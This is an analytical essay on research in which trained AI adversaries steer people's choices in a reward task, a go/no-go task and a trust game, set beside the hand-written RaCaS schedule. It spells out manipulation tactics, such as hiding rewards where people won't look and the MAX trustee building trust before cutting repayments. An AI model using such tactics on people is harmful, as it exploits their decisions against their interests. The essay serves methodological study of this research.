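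One of the adversary's tactics in Dezfouli and colleagues' simulations may explain why so little carried over. The human surrogate sometimes tended to go back to the target right after trying the nontarget option and getting no reward. The adversary exploited this by placing a nontarget reward on the next trial, when the surrogate was unlikely to choose that option.

An adversary can't exploit a Q-learner this way. Suppose the learner's values are 0.5 for the target and 0.2 for the other option, with α = 0.2 and β = 3, so that it picks the nontarget option 29% of the time. An unrewarded try lowers that option's value to 0.16 and the probability of choosing it again to 27%. If the adversary placed a reward on the nontarget option on the next trial, the learner would find it more than a quarter of the time, and would then be more likely to choose that option again.

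Dan and Loewenstein had found the same kind of specialization with a different pair of models. They optimized schedules for CATIE, a rival model of human choice, and tested them on a Q-learner. The fixed schedule produced a bias of 53%, and the reactive one, which responds to the learner's choices, produced 52%. On CATIE itself, the reactive schedule had produced a bias six points higher than the fixed one.

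The swap test leaves open whether people and Q-learners have largely separate weaknesses, because the training didn't reward an adversary for working on more than one kind of learner. A policy that did fairly well against both surrogates may exist, but the selection procedure would have rejected it in favor of one that did better against a single surrogate.

The adversaries may also have had poor estimates of their new opponents' states. The two surrogates differ in size, so an adversary built to read one's hidden state can't directly read the other's. The natural solution is the one used with live participants, where the adversary's original surrogate tracks the new opponent's choices. If the swap test did this, the adversary had both a poor estimate of the opponent's state and a policy suited to a different opponent, and the test can't separate the two problems.

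Chance differences between training runs may also have affected the swap test, because Dezfouli and colleagues chose a single best adversary for each kind of learner. The drops of 16 and 21 points are large enough that luck is unlikely to explain them entirely, but another pair of adversaries that scored equally well against the learners they were trained on might have kept more of their effect, or less. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) applies a similar cross-test to simulated highway driving. It trains a driving policy among cars that follow one model of human behavior, then evaluates it among cars that follow each of the others. It repeats the training three times per model with different random seeds, which gives some idea of how much the results vary by luck.

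## Three experiments on people

All the figures in those comparisons came from simulation. To test whether their adversaries could steer people, Dezfouli and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for each of their three tasks. The surrogates and adversaries had already been trained, and their weights stayed fixed while people played, so one person's session did not affect how an adversary behaved with the next.

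### The two-option task

The 157 people who played the two-option task chose the target on an average of 70% of trials, compared with 76.4% for the surrogate in simulation. The researchers excluded no one from the analysis. Their statistical test found that a result this lopsided would occur less than once in a thousand experiments if people had no overall preference for the target.

The 70% is the share of choices that went to the target square, averaged over people. The average person chose the target 70 times and the other square 30 times, so the adversary gained about 20 choices over an even split. *AI can now learn to manipulate human behaviour* (Donnellan, 2021), an article from CSIRO, the Australian science agency where Dezfouli worked, reports that the AI "was successful about 70% of the time", which is easy to misread as meaning that it succeeded with seven people in ten.

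Dezfouli and colleagues describe two simulated sessions between the adversary and the human surrogate. In the first, the adversary began by rewarding the target on consecutive trials. Once the surrogate had settled on the target, the adversary started placing rewards under the other square, where they mostly went unseen. Meanwhile, it rewarded the target on only some trials, which psychologists call partial reinforcement. This hardly lowered the probability that the surrogate would choose the target again.

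This saved target rewards for later. When the surrogate chose the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often, so that the surrogate would probably be rewarded if it went back.

In the second session, the surrogate tended to alternate between the target and nontarget options, and the adversary hid the nontarget rewards on trials when the surrogate returned to the target. Choosing the nontarget option twice in a row would have revealed one. Trying an option once and then leaving it is reasonable when each try uses a turn, but against this adversary a single try was reliably misleading.

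Both sessions were picked as illustrations, and the surrogate made the choices in them, so they don't show how often the adversary used each tactic on the 157 people or which tactic contributed most to steering them. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues look for a more systematic explanation. They replace the surrogate with a four-unit network, the size selected in all 25 cross-validation folds, and map how its internal state moves in response to an adversary's rewards.

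Dezfouli and colleagues judged the bias against a theoretical baseline of 50%. If rewards were random and the squares were otherwise alike, people would have no reason to favor either one, so their choices should split evenly on average. The researchers did not have a second group from the same pool play with random rewards, or with a simple schedule prepared in advance. A random-reward group would have revealed any ordinary preference for one side of the screen, which could matter because the researchers fixed the target before the experiment began (their example is the left square).

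A group given a simple schedule would have been even more useful, because it would have shown how many of the 20 extra choices depended on the adversary's training. That number may have been very few, since Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' hand-written algorithm produced a bias of 69.8% in other people under the same reward budget.

The 2020 paper doesn't compare the adversary's 70% with the bias produced by schedules fixed in advance, though the data for a rough comparison already existed. The people whose choices trained the surrogate had played under such schedules, so their records contain the bias that each one produced. (Dan and Loewenstein, who published the data, mention 400 people, and Dezfouli and colleagues used 484.)

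The researchers wanted to know whether a network fitted to ordinary choices had captured enough about people to expose their weaknesses. Their summary opens with the motto "What I cannot efficiently break, I cannot understand." A clear bias in real people supports the idea that the network had captured enough, even if a simpler method could have produced the same bias. It gives much less support to the idea that people should fear trained adversaries in particular.

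People also lost little money by choosing the target, because each reward was a smiley face worth one cent. Someone who chose the target on all 100 trials would find all 25 of its rewards and earn 25 cents, which is also what someone would earn on average by flipping a coin on every trial and finding half of the 50 rewards. Earning more required guessing better than chance, and even guessing right every time would earn only 50 cents.

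### The go/no-go task

In the go/no-go task, the adversary had no rewards to give. People had to press the space bar as fast as they could for the common shape (an orange circle, say) but not for the rare one (a blue triangle). Nine in ten of the 350 shapes called for a press, so pressing became a habit and people sometimes did it at the wrong moment. (Dezfouli and colleagues state the constraint at one point as 90% no-go trials. This is a slip for 90% go trials, as the rest of the paper makes clear.)

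The open-loop adversary ordered the shapes to cause as many errors as possible, getting people to press for a rare shape or miss a common one. The adversary ran on a remote server in the other two tasks, but the shapes in this one came too quickly for that, so the researchers ran it in each participant's web browser.

People made 9.5 errors on average when the rare shapes came in random order. A separate group of 139 people averaged 11.7 errors with the adversary's order, an increase of 23%. The overall error rate was 3.3% instead of 2.7%. If every error was a mistaken press, people got about 33% of the 35 rare shapes wrong instead of 27%. Dezfouli and colleagues concede that the effect may seem modest but argue that any significant change is an achievement in such a stripped-down task.

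The adversary spread the rare shapes over the whole session but put more of them toward the end. In the random-order data, people became worse at holding back as the session went on, so they were more likely to respond by mistake to a rare shape that came late.

Delaying the rare shapes too much would defeat the purpose. If all 35 fell in the last 70 trials, half the shapes in that stretch would be rare, and people would soon stop pressing by habit. They would also need to stay alert for only a short time. The adversary had to place rare shapes late enough to take advantage of the growing rate of mistakes, but spread them out enough to keep them unexpected.

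Some of the extra errors may therefore have come from moving difficult trials to a point where people were already making more mistakes. After seeing the pattern, the researchers could have written a similar schedule by hand, making the rare shapes gradually more frequent. They compared the adversary only with a random order, so the experiment can't separate the effect of this gradual increase from that of anything subtler in the trained policy.

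In the go/no-go task, the adversary would have treated a person who never made a mistake the same as one who made thirty. Its only information about people came from the records used to fit the surrogate. Public accounts of the research missed this. In its news release, CSIRO (2021) described a machine that used participants' responses as they played to find weaknesses in their decision-making. That is a fair, if loose, description of the two-option and trust tasks, where the surrogate's hidden state tracked each person's choices.

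This also means that people could not have thrown the adversary off by behaving unusually. In proto.life's *Artificial Intelligence Is Learning to Manipulate You* (2021), Angeliki Lazaridou, a DeepMind researcher who took no part in the study, suggests that the task moves so fast that people would keep making the mistakes even if they knew about the trick. That is plausible for a motor habit, but the study did not test a forewarned group. Someone who knew that rare shapes would become more common late in the task might well slow down at that point.

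The researchers also excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors. About three quarters of the random-order participants stayed under this limit. That left 770 people for fitting the surrogate, which implies that roughly 1,030 had taken part. The researchers then applied the same limit to the people who faced the adversary.

The cutoff at 32 errors removes anyone who pressed the space bar for every shape without looking, which gives exactly 35 errors, and anyone who never pressed it, which gives 315. But it also excludes people based on the number that the experiment was trying to change. If the adversary's order pushed a careless person from 30 errors to 33, the cutoff removed that person and lowered the adversary's average, which would make the measured effect too small. The effect on the least careful quarter of people is unknown, and they may be the easiest to push into mistakes.

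### The trust task

In the trust task, unlike in the other two, the person can see everything the adversary does. In each of the ten rounds, the person (the "investor") receives 20 units and may send some to the adversary (the "trustee"). The amount sent is tripled, and the adversary can repay part of it.

Suppose that the person invests 10 units and keeps 10. The trustee receives 30, returns 10 and keeps 20. The person now has 10 + 10 = 20, so both end the round with 20 units. Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2018), in *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction*, give the general formulas. If the person invests a units and gets b back,

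person's earnings = 20 − a + b

trustee's earnings = 3a − b

In each round, the two players together earn 20 + 2a, where a is the amount the person invests. Every unit invested adds two units to this total, while repayments only move money from one player to the other. The total ranges from 20, when the person invests nothing, to 60, when the person invests everything.

In Dezfouli and colleagues' experiments, a trustee called MAX tried to earn as much as possible, and one called FAIR tried to even out the two players' totals. To get data for the surrogate, the researchers first had 232 people play with a trustee that made its repayments at random. They then had 209 people play with MAX and 155 with FAIR.

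The paper mistakenly calls this first condition a "random investor". People were the investors throughout, and the trustee acted at random. *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, by Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, confirms this by linking to a demonstration of the task "with random repayments".

proto.life gives approximate figures for the trustee's average earnings and for the joint total in each condition. The other amounts in the table follow from the formulas above, since the joint total over ten rounds is 200 plus twice the amount invested.

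| Trustee | Trustee earned | Person earned | Person invested | Trustee returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 270 | 145 | 108 | 53 (16% of what it received) |
| FAIR | 230 | 240 | 135 | 175 (43%) |
| Random | 190 | 260 | 125 | 185 (49%) |

The bottom row helps check these figures. A trustee that picks at random among the five repayment levels, evenly spaced from 0 to 100%, should return 50% on average, and the derived figure is 49%.

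People who faced MAX ended with about 145 units, although they could have had 200 by never investing. At one cent per unit, trusting MAX cost them about 55 cents on average. This is the only one of the three tasks in which the adversary clearly left people worse off than if they had refused to cooperate.

MAX could encourage people to keep investing by repaying them generously. In the random condition, people generally invested more after the trustee had returned a larger share in the previous round. Each unit MAX returned cost it one unit, but each unit the person later invested brought it three. Returning 7 units was worthwhile if it raised the person's later investments by a total of 3 units and MAX kept the resulting 9 units. A generous repayment could easily earn back its cost with many rounds to go, but probably not with only one or two left, and in the last round it could earn nothing.

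MAX's policy followed this logic. It began with high repayments, then cut them sharply, and it returned nothing in the last round. Its repayments also depended on how much the person had invested. If somebody invested only about 20% of their money in an early round, MAX would return as much as 75% of what it received. For an investment of 4 units, MAX would receive 12 and return 9, more than doubling the person's investment. Returning the same percentage on a full investment of 20 would cost it 45 units. A high percentage therefore cost MAX the least when people trusted it with little money, and these people had the most room to increase their investments.

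MAX risked losing the investor's cooperation if it cut repayments too early. Hula and colleagues, including Dayan, describe a game between two people in which the trustee returned little in the third round and the investor sent nothing in the fourth. The same happened in the sixth and seventh. A generous repayment in the eighth round got the investor to send a little again, but the trustee then kept everything in the tenth. Hula and colleagues account for such breakdowns by adding "irritation" to their model of the players. An irritated investor may stop cooperating even when cooperation would pay, so a trustee needs to anticipate this reaction if it is to profit.

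An adversary would also naturally work through repayments. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* (Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues, 2025) combined 68 studies with more than 8,000 participants and measured how much people's investments (or, in a few studies, their ratings of the partner's trustworthiness) changed between the start and end of a game. The share of money that the partner returned had by far the strongest influence on this change. On that evidence, a partner that returned only 16% in every round should steadily lose people's trust. MAX also returned 16% on average, but it repaid well at the beginning, when good repayments could still affect many later investments.

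People invested an average of 10.8 units a round with MAX, according to the derived figures. This is close to the average in the games between people that Hula and colleagues analyzed, which was about half of the 20 units. The comparison is rough, since those players were volunteers in a different study and more than half of the trustees had borderline personality disorder, which tended to reduce investments later in the game. But it suggests that MAX took most of the money without discouraging people from investing.

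MAX could not have exploited a perfectly calculating investor. Such an investor would invest nothing in the tenth round, because the trustee would have no reason to return anything. The trustee would then have no reason to build trust in the ninth round, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. As Hula and colleagues note, real people do not play this way. They usually earn more as a result because investing creates money, but against MAX their willingness to invest led to a loss.

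FAIR had a different problem, because it could close the gap between the two players' earnings only if people invested enough. The players earn the same amount in a round when the trustee returns b = 2a − 10 units on an investment of a. For an investment of 10, the trustee must return 10 of the 30 units it receives, and for an investment of 20 it must return half of the 60. If the person invests less than 5, the formula gives a negative number, so the person is ahead even if the trustee returns nothing.

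FAIR also could not always split a round evenly, because it had only five repayment levels to choose from. After an investment of 10, returning 25% leaves the person with 17.5 units and the trustee with 22.5, while returning 50% leaves them with 25 and 15. Returning 25% in two such rounds and 50% in a third gives each player 60 units in total. FAIR could balance repayments across rounds like this because its score depended only on the gap at the end of the game. When the person invested about 10 units, FAIR returned around 30% on average, close to the third that an even split requires.

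In the early rounds, FAIR also made high repayments to people who invested little, much as MAX did, and this widened the gap in earnings. If a person invests 4 units and the trustee returns nothing, the person has 16 and the trustee 12. If the trustee returns half, the person has 22 and the trustee 6. But these repayments encouraged people to invest more, and larger investments gave FAIR enough money to even out the totals later. Investments rose over the rounds, and people invested more in total with FAIR than with either of the other trustees.

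The gap in FAIR's games was smaller than in either of the other conditions, and MAX earned significantly more than the other trustees. Dezfouli and colleagues report a test for paired scores here, although the groups consisted of different people. They presumably ran the version for separate groups, as they did in the go/no-go task. The actual gap in FAIR's games was probably wider than the 10 units in the table, because the person was ahead in some games and the trustee in others, and these differences partly cancel when each side's earnings are averaged. The researchers avoided this problem by measuring the size of the gap in each game, whichever player was ahead.

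The table also shows that people earned less with FAIR (about 240 units) than with the random trustee (260). The random trustee returned half of everything, which is more than an even split requires unless the person invests all 20 units, so people who played with it earned well more than their partner. FAIR increased the joint total by about 20 units but kept a larger share for itself than the random trustee did. "Fair" here means equal earnings, which left people slightly worse off than with the random trustee, though still better off than if they had invested nothing. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on more than who earned what.

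As in the other tasks, the baseline was random behavior. Earning more than a random trustee doesn't seem very hard, since a random trustee gives away half of what it receives on average, and sometimes all of it. A trustee that returned a third every time until the last few rounds and then nothing might have earned as much as MAX, or more, but the researchers didn't test any fixed rule of this kind on people. MAX also earned far less than the theoretical limit of 600 units, which a trustee could reach only if someone invested everything in all ten rounds and got nothing back.

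### Recruitment and pay

The pay was low in all three tasks. Everyone received $0.40 for taking part, and the go/no-go task had no bonus, so people lost no money by making mistakes in it.

Only an experiment with different stakes could show how higher pay would change the results. In the go/no-go task, people would probably concentrate harder and make fewer errors under either order. In the two-option task, more effort might not help, because the adversary works by controlling the rewards that people see. It can steer someone who follows those rewards closely, but not a bored participant who clicks at random. In the trust task, if each unit were worth a dollar, people might risk less or notice sooner that MAX was returning less.

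Another weakness is that the comparison groups in the go/no-go and trust tasks took part at different times. The researchers first collected data under random conditions, used it to train the adversary, and then recruited people to face it. The pool of available online workers may have changed in between. Such a change seems unlikely to explain an 80-unit difference between MAX and the random trustee, but it is a more serious concern for a difference of 2.2 errors.

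Random assignment deals with this problem by letting chance decide who goes into which group. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin also fitted a model to people's decisions and used it to influence others. Their participants received recommendations from an AI system and were randomly assigned to see either ordinary explanations of them or explanations altered to push people toward a chosen decision. Everyone working on a given task saw the same AI predictions. Dezfouli and colleagues could have recruited new participants and randomly assigned each one to either the adversary or a random-order group.

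Donnellan acknowledges that the three experiments involved "limited and unrealistic situations". In CSIRO's news release, Dezfouli calls the research theoretical but its implications "potentially quite staggering". The experiments support the first claim better than the second. Each adversary had one session with each person, and its influence was measured only while it controlled the rewards, the shapes or the repayments. The researchers did not bring people back the next day to see whether they still preferred the left square, or whether those who had lost money to MAX were slower to trust the next trustee.

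## Learned models compared with hand-written rules

Dezfouli and colleagues compared their adversaries only with random behavior, so their experiments don't show whether steering people requires a learned model. Dan and Loewenstein had raised nearly the same question a year earlier. They contrasted *choice architecture*, which uses qualitative principles from psychology to shape what people choose, with *choice engineering*, which uses quantitative models of choice. The first term comes from the economist Richard Thaler, who used it to mean nudging people's choices without changing what the options are worth.

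A principle identifies something that affects behavior, while a model also estimates the size of the effect. For example, the psychologist Edward Thorndike's Law of Effect holds that people and animals tend to repeat responses they find satisfying, but it is too vague to determine when to give each reward under the reward budget. Dan and Loewenstein compare the problem to planning a seminar with a different guest lecturer each week. The organizer knows which lecturers will be interesting and wants good attendance all year. An architect might add a second principle, that first impressions count, and schedule the best lecturers first. An engineer with an accurate model of the students could calculate the best order.

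### When the model is wrong

Dan and Loewenstein tried both approaches on a simulated Q-learner in the two-option task.

| Schedule | Model behind it | Bias in the Q-learner |
|---|---|---|
| Target rewards first, nontarget rewards last | None | 55% |
| Fixed in advance | Q-learning | 64% |
| Reacts to choices | Q-learning | 70% |
| Fixed in advance | CATIE | 53% |
| Reacts to choices | CATIE | 52% |

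Engineering with the right model of human choice clearly beat the simple schedule, but with the wrong model it did slightly worse than that schedule, and reacting to the learner's choices didn't help.

CATIE comes from *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect*, which analyzes a wide set of learning experiments. People choose an option more often in the long run if it has good outcomes, but in the short run they can choose it less often after a good outcome, which a Q-learner never does.

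Suppose a designer believes that people tend to leave an option just after it pays. A reward on the nontarget option then looks like a cheap way to send somebody back to the target. Now try it on a Q-learner whose values are 0.5 for the target and 0.2 for the other option, with α = 0.2 and β = 3. The reward raises the lower value to 0.36, and the chance that the learner picks the nontarget option again goes up from 29% to 40%. The designer has paid for the opposite of the intended effect. (This is an invented case, and the CATIE schedules may have failed for other reasons.)

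Optimization makes such mistakes more likely because it favors schedules that fit the model's peculiarities, which a different learner is unlikely to share. The first-impressions schedule relies only on the idea that early rewards create a preference. That idea holds for many kinds of learner, although the schedule exploits none of them very well.

The reactive schedule did 15 points better than the simple one when its model was right and only 3 points worse when its model was wrong. An engineer choosing between the two would therefore do better on average with the reactive schedule if the chance that its model was right were more than about one in six. But a right model in these simulations had the exact equation and the exact parameters, and nobody has such a model of a person. The simple schedule might also work better on people than on a Q-learner. Only an experiment on people could show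 how architects and engineers compare in practice.

### The competition

Dan and Loewenstein therefore announced the Choice Engineering Competition, which anyone could enter, in teams of any size. In the static track, entrants submitted a list that fixed every reward in advance. In the dynamic track, they submitted a program that set the rewards for each trial based on the record of past rewards and choices. Entrants also had to explain their design and state whether they were architects or engineers. To help the engineers, the organizers released the data that Dezfouli and colleagues later used to fit their surrogate.

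The organizers then tested the submitted schedules on 3,521 Mechanical Turk workers, assigning each person at random to one schedule. They used the successive rejects method, which gives more participants to the schedules doing better so far. This saves money on weak schedules and gives more precise estimates for the leading ones.

The winner was a hand-written program called RaCaS, short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". Haran Shani-Narkiss and Oren Amsalem designed it, and the psychologist Baruch Eitam joined them later to interpret the results. The account of the results below is the winning team's own, but it uses data that the organizers collected and made public.

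### How RaCaS works

The team started with fixed schedules. *Behind RaCaS*, their background post on the project, describes three ideas: cluster the target's rewards early, delay many of the other rewards until the end, and hide the rest on trials right after the person has won something. They reasoned that people rarely switch just after a reward. Their best fixed schedule produced a bias of roughly 64% in the competition.

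That last idea would have failed in the snack task that Dezfouli and colleagues studied in 2019, where healthy people tended to switch buttons right after a reward. It evidently worked well enough in this task, but an architect's principles, like a model, can be wrong about a particular task.

The idea for the reactive program came from testing the fixed schedules. As the two designers and their lab colleagues clicked through hundreds of trials, the colleagues kept saying that they had figured out the logic or knew how to get the rewards, even though the rewards were set in advance and no choice could influence them. The designers concluded that people were drawn to the feeling of understanding a pattern, so they built a program that gave people a pattern to understand.

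RaCaS rewards the target at regular intervals that change over six stages.

| Trials | Which choices of the target pay |
|---|---|
| 1–11 | Every second |
| 12–25 | Every third |
| 26–40 | Every fourth |
| 41–60 | Every fifth |
| 61–80 | Every fourth |
| 81–100 | Every third |

In the first stage, a participant picks the target and gets no reward, picks it again and gets one, and soon notices the alternation. Then the reward moves from the second pick to the third, and a participant who keeps picking the target can discover the new rule. Each rule is simple enough to work out, and each stage lasts long enough for the participant to confirm it.

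If the person tries the other option, the sequence stops and restarts only after they have gone back to the target for a while, so a person who explores loses the pattern as well as a turn. After ten unrewarded choices in a row, RaCaS switches to an easier version to draw the person back.

RaCaS also has to place 25 rewards on the nontarget option. During the pattern, it places them only on trials when the target also pays. For example, a person in the second stage who has made two unrewarded choices of the target and expects the third to pay has the least reason to switch at that point. RaCaS then places a reward on the nontarget option, where the person will probably never see it. It puts any leftover nontarget rewards in the final trials.

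Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary needs a learned model of human choice to estimate when someone is unlikely to pick the nontarget option. RaCaS creates those moments by getting people to follow a pattern. Once a person is following it, the program can guess their next choice by counting.

Under the stage rules alone, someone who always chose the target would use up its 25 rewards at around trial 90. Most people didn't always choose it, which stalled the pattern and left target rewards to hand out late. The team considers these late rewards a waste that a better version could avoid. The idea is simple, but *Behind RaCaS* reports that special cases like these made the code more complicated than its designers had expected.

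### What happened to the participants

The team entered two nearly identical versions, which produced biases of 70.4% and 69.2%, an average of 69.8% across 262 people. Each beat the best fixed schedule by about five points, which puts that schedule at around 65%.

RaCaS had an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 1.16. This is the average shift from 50% divided by the standard deviation, so individual scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points. RaCaS worked well on average, but if the distribution of scores was roughly bell-shaped, about one person in eight chose the target no more than half the time.

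Participants who faced RaCaS won about 25.4 rewards on average, close to the 25 that random choices would bring. Those who faced the other algorithms averaged at least three more. In the RaCaS group, participants who split their choices fairly evenly (40 to 60% on the target) won 28, compared with 24.6 for the rest. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues explain that the nontarget option often held many rewards in the last trials, and people who were still willing to explore found them.

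Following a pattern that offered no extra reward cost people a few cents, but only compared with what attentive people could earn under other schedules. They did no worse than they would have by flipping a coin.

The team thinks the regularity attracted people, and argues that models based only on reward learning can't fully explain the results. People also chose the target faster than the other option, and the difference was larger in people with a stronger bias. This difference in speed would fit people following a known pattern, but it would fit a habit equally well.

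RaCaS rewards the target early, hides rewards on the other option, and makes people choose the target several times in a row to get a reward. Hiding rewards would by itself make the target look better to an ordinary reward learner. The repetition could also matter, since *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* reports that repeatedly choosing an option helps create a preference for it.

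The competition didn't include a version of RaCaS that gave the same number of rewards at irregular intervals, the obvious way to isolate the effect of the pattern. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues propose experiments like this and say they can't yet separate the effect of predictability from the effects of a feeling of control, direct reinforcement or an aversion to risk. The 69.8% is solid evidence that the program works, but much weaker evidence for their explanation of why it works.

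### RaCaS and the trained adversary

The trained adversary's 70% and RaCaS's 69.8% are nearly identical. Dezfouli and colleagues based their version of the task on Dan and Loewenstein's and used the same reward budget, recruitment platform and pay, so the comparison is unusually close for two separate studies. It shows that steering people this far in this task does not require a fitted model of human choice.

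The team's own fixed list of rewards produced most of the trained adversary's effect. It moved people about 14 points away from an even split, to 64%, compared with 20 points for the adversary. The list took no training and did not react to anything the participants did. The surrogate, the reinforcement learning and the live tracking of each participant therefore added at most about six points to what a good hand-written list achieved.

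The comparison can't show that the two reactive methods are equally good, because they were tested in separate studies with different participants. Sampling error alone could hide a real difference. If people's scores varied as much under the trained adversary as under RaCaS, the margin of error on the gap between the two averages is about 3.4 points either way. A new experiment could compare the methods much more reliably for a few hundred dollars by randomly assigning a few hundred workers to each method and a third group to a good fixed list.

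RaCaS was also the best of all the entries in a competition, whereas the adversary was one team's single attempt on people. If Dezfouli and colleagues had entered a dozen trained adversaries, the best might have done better than 70%. But Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe some of their design decisions as arbitrary and expect tuning to improve RaCaS, so a hand-written rule could probably do better than 69.8%.

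The methods may have reached similar results because they use similar tactics. Both reward the target heavily at first and then less often, and both hide the nontarget rewards. RaCaS's designers arrived at these tactics by thinking about people. When somebody strays from the target, the adversary briefly gives more rewards on it, whereas RaCaS suspends its pattern until the person commits again. If the shared tactics explain most of the effect, then people's attraction to regular patterns may contribute less than RaCaS's designers believe, and training against the surrogate may have produced tactics that a good designer could have guessed.

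### When a model is worth the trouble

The strength of the trained adversary is that its designers needed to know little. Dezfouli and colleagues applied nearly the same procedure to the go/no-go and trust tasks, where RaCaS would not work because there are no two options to reward in a pattern. They only had to change the scoring to get FAIR instead of MAX. A designer writing rules by hand would have needed a new strategy for each goal.

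Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020) make a similar case for models in *Optimal nudging*, using a different kind of task. Their 150 participants chose among six gambles, each of which paid a different amount depending on the color of a ball drawn from an urn. Some of the payoffs were hidden, and revealing one took up to four clicks at a cost of one point each. The researchers could cut these costs by a total of six points per problem. They spread the cuts at random for half the problems. For the other half, a computer searched for the cuts that would most help a decision maker who weighs the value of each piece of information against its cost.

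People earned an average of 89.66 points with the computed cuts and 81.55 with the random ones. With the computed cuts, they spent fewer points on clicks and chose better gambles. The method needed no recordings of earlier participants, because the researchers based their model of the decision maker on a theory instead of fitting a network. It also produced a new nudge for every problem automatically, which would be tedious to do by hand. Replacing one formula would have changed the goal, for instance to getting people to choose a particular gamble.

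Callaway and colleagues' experiment can't support their suggestion that such a method could find better nudges than a person would, because it compared the method only with random cuts. The search also used the true values of the hidden payoffs, so some of the eight-point gain probably came from that information and not from the model of the decision maker. A person with the same information could have followed a crude rule, such as making the largest payoffs of the best gamble free to reveal. The 2020 experiments also lack a comparison with a hand-written rule.

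Hand-written rules have practical advantages. A reader can see from a short table what RaCaS will do on trial 50 and argue about whether it is a good idea. Dezfouli and colleagues had to run simulations and interpret the results to learn what their trained adversary does. Smaller surrogates, such as George and colleagues' four-unit network, may narrow this difference, but an adversary trained on an interpretable surrogate isn't necessarily as easy to interpret. Rules also take little work to build if someone has the right insight, but that insight is often hard to get. RaCaS's designers could look for it by repeatedly trying the task on themselves, because the task was so simple. It's hard to see how they would have done the same for a task that takes weeks, or for people very unlike their colleagues.

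A designer could combine the two approaches by keeping RaCaS's basic pattern and using a surrogate to tune the length of each stage, or by including RaCaS among the candidates when selecting an adversary. Either would require a surrogate that responds to regular patterns as people do. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted theirs to people who had played under fixed schedules, which never broke off a pattern because a player strayed. If such interruptions help keep people on the target, the surrogate had no examples from which to learn that effect.

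## Errors of the model, differences between people, and detection

The adversary in the two-option task achieved a bias of 76.4% against its surrogate but only 70% against people. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because the margin of error on an average over 157 people would be about 2.7 points if their scores varied as much as people's scores did under RaCaS. The trust-task adversaries also did slightly worse on people than in simulation.

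The gap between the average bias in simulation and in real sessions means that some of the surrogate's probabilities were wrong for the people who faced the adversary. Differences between people would not produce a gap on their own, even though one network had to stand in for everybody. Suppose that for every possible history of choices and rewards, the surrogate gave the true share of people with that history who would choose the target next. Each possible session would then be as likely in simulation as with real people, so the average bias would match however much individuals differed.

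Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the model's predictions may have been wrong because these people came from a different pool than the people who supplied the data. They later raise extrapolation error as a general risk of the method. The people in Dan and Loewenstein's data had played only under fixed schedules, while the adversary tries to make it common for someone to try an option 20 times and find nothing. If rewards fall at random on a quarter of trials, the chance of that is about 0.3%, or one or two people out of 484, though some of the actual schedules may have been more lopsided.

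The surrogate's errors in such situations could make it either easier or harder to steer than people are. Training pushes the adversary toward histories in which the surrogate is easy to steer, rather than those in which it is hard to steer, and some of these are easy only because the surrogate is wrong. Simulation therefore tends to overestimate how well the adversary can steer people, even if the surrogate's errors balance out on average.

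*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* measures how wrong a good predictor of choices can be about how rewards affect them, using simulated learners whose true rule is known. In one condition, the learners chose among four options based on past rewards, with no habit of repeating or switching. The test kept each learner's choices but swapped in another learner's rewards. This raised the true rule's loss by 2.067 per choice. The loss of a gated recurrent network, the type Dezfouli and colleagues used, rose by only 0.458, because the network relied much less on the rewards. A simple Q-learning rule predicted the original choices worse than the network did (a loss of 0.556 against 0.412), but its probabilities changed more like the true ones when the rewards changed. In a second task, however, a fine-tuned language model did better than the simple rule on both measures.

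A surrogate that responded too weakly to rewards everywhere would make people look harder to steer than they are. In the 2020 results, people were harder to steer than the surrogate suggested, so this fault alone can't explain the gap.

### Separating the two causes

An experiment could separate a difference in pools from extrapolation error by recruiting everyone from one pool at one time and randomly assigning them to ordinary fixed schedules or to the adversary. The old surrogate would predict both groups' choices, and the experimenters would check whether, for example, people choose the target 90% of the time when the surrogate gives it a 90% probability. If the surrogate is inaccurate even for the ordinary group, though it was accurate for the people in the original data, the pools differ. If it is inaccurate only for the steered group, the cause is extrapolation error. Comparing losses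 would be less informative because steered choices are more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

Part of this check needs no new participants because it can use the 157 existing steered sessions. The 2020 paper reports the bias in those sessions but not how accurately the surrogate predicted participants' choices in them.

Small errors could still escape the check because, as *mini-psych-agent* points out, they compound only when the surrogate's later choices depend on its own earlier ones. A more direct test would also help. It would fit a new surrogate to the new ordinary group, train a new adversary on it, and see whether the gap closes when the adversary faces more people from the same pool. If most of the gap remains, differences between the pools were not its main cause.

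### Testing, refitting and testing again

Dezfouli and colleagues propose a remedy for extrapolation error. They describe it for an experimenter who wants people to show some pattern of behavior but doesn't know which settings produce it. The experimenter fits a surrogate, trains an open-loop adversary to find promising settings, and tries them on people. If the pattern doesn't appear, the experimenter refits the surrogate with the new data included and repeats the cycle. The researchers "conjecture that the procedure will often converge" but offer no proof, and they ran only one round for each of their own adversaries.

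Another round of the two-option task would be cheap. At about 65 cents each, 157 people cost roughly $100 before the marketplace's fees.

Refitting the surrogate after each round of tests on people should leave it with fewer large mistakes, as long as each round uses new participants and habits don't differ between rounds. If the first adversary exploits a mistake in the surrogate, the tests produce data in exactly the situations where the mistake occurs. The refitted surrogate no longer makes that mistake, so the next adversary has to exploit a different one.

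But the loop corrects only the errors that the adversary exploits. RaCaS is based on the idea that people are drawn to regular patterns of reward. If the surrogate underestimates this attraction, regular patterns then bring the adversary no benefit in simulation, so it never uses them, and the experiments never produce the data that would correct the surrogate. The loop can then converge, with simulation and experiment in full agreement, and still miss a better tactic. An experimenter could reduce this risk by giving some participants in every round schedules that the adversary didn't choose.

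People who adapt to the adversary are a harder problem. Suppose the same people play every week, discover that leftover rewards tend to pile up under the other square near the end, and start checking it late in the session. The refitted surrogate learns this, and the new adversary gets rid of those rewards earlier. People then learn to check earlier, so the adversary can hide rewards late in the session again. Each refit is accurate about last week's players, but the process can go in circles because the players keep adapting.

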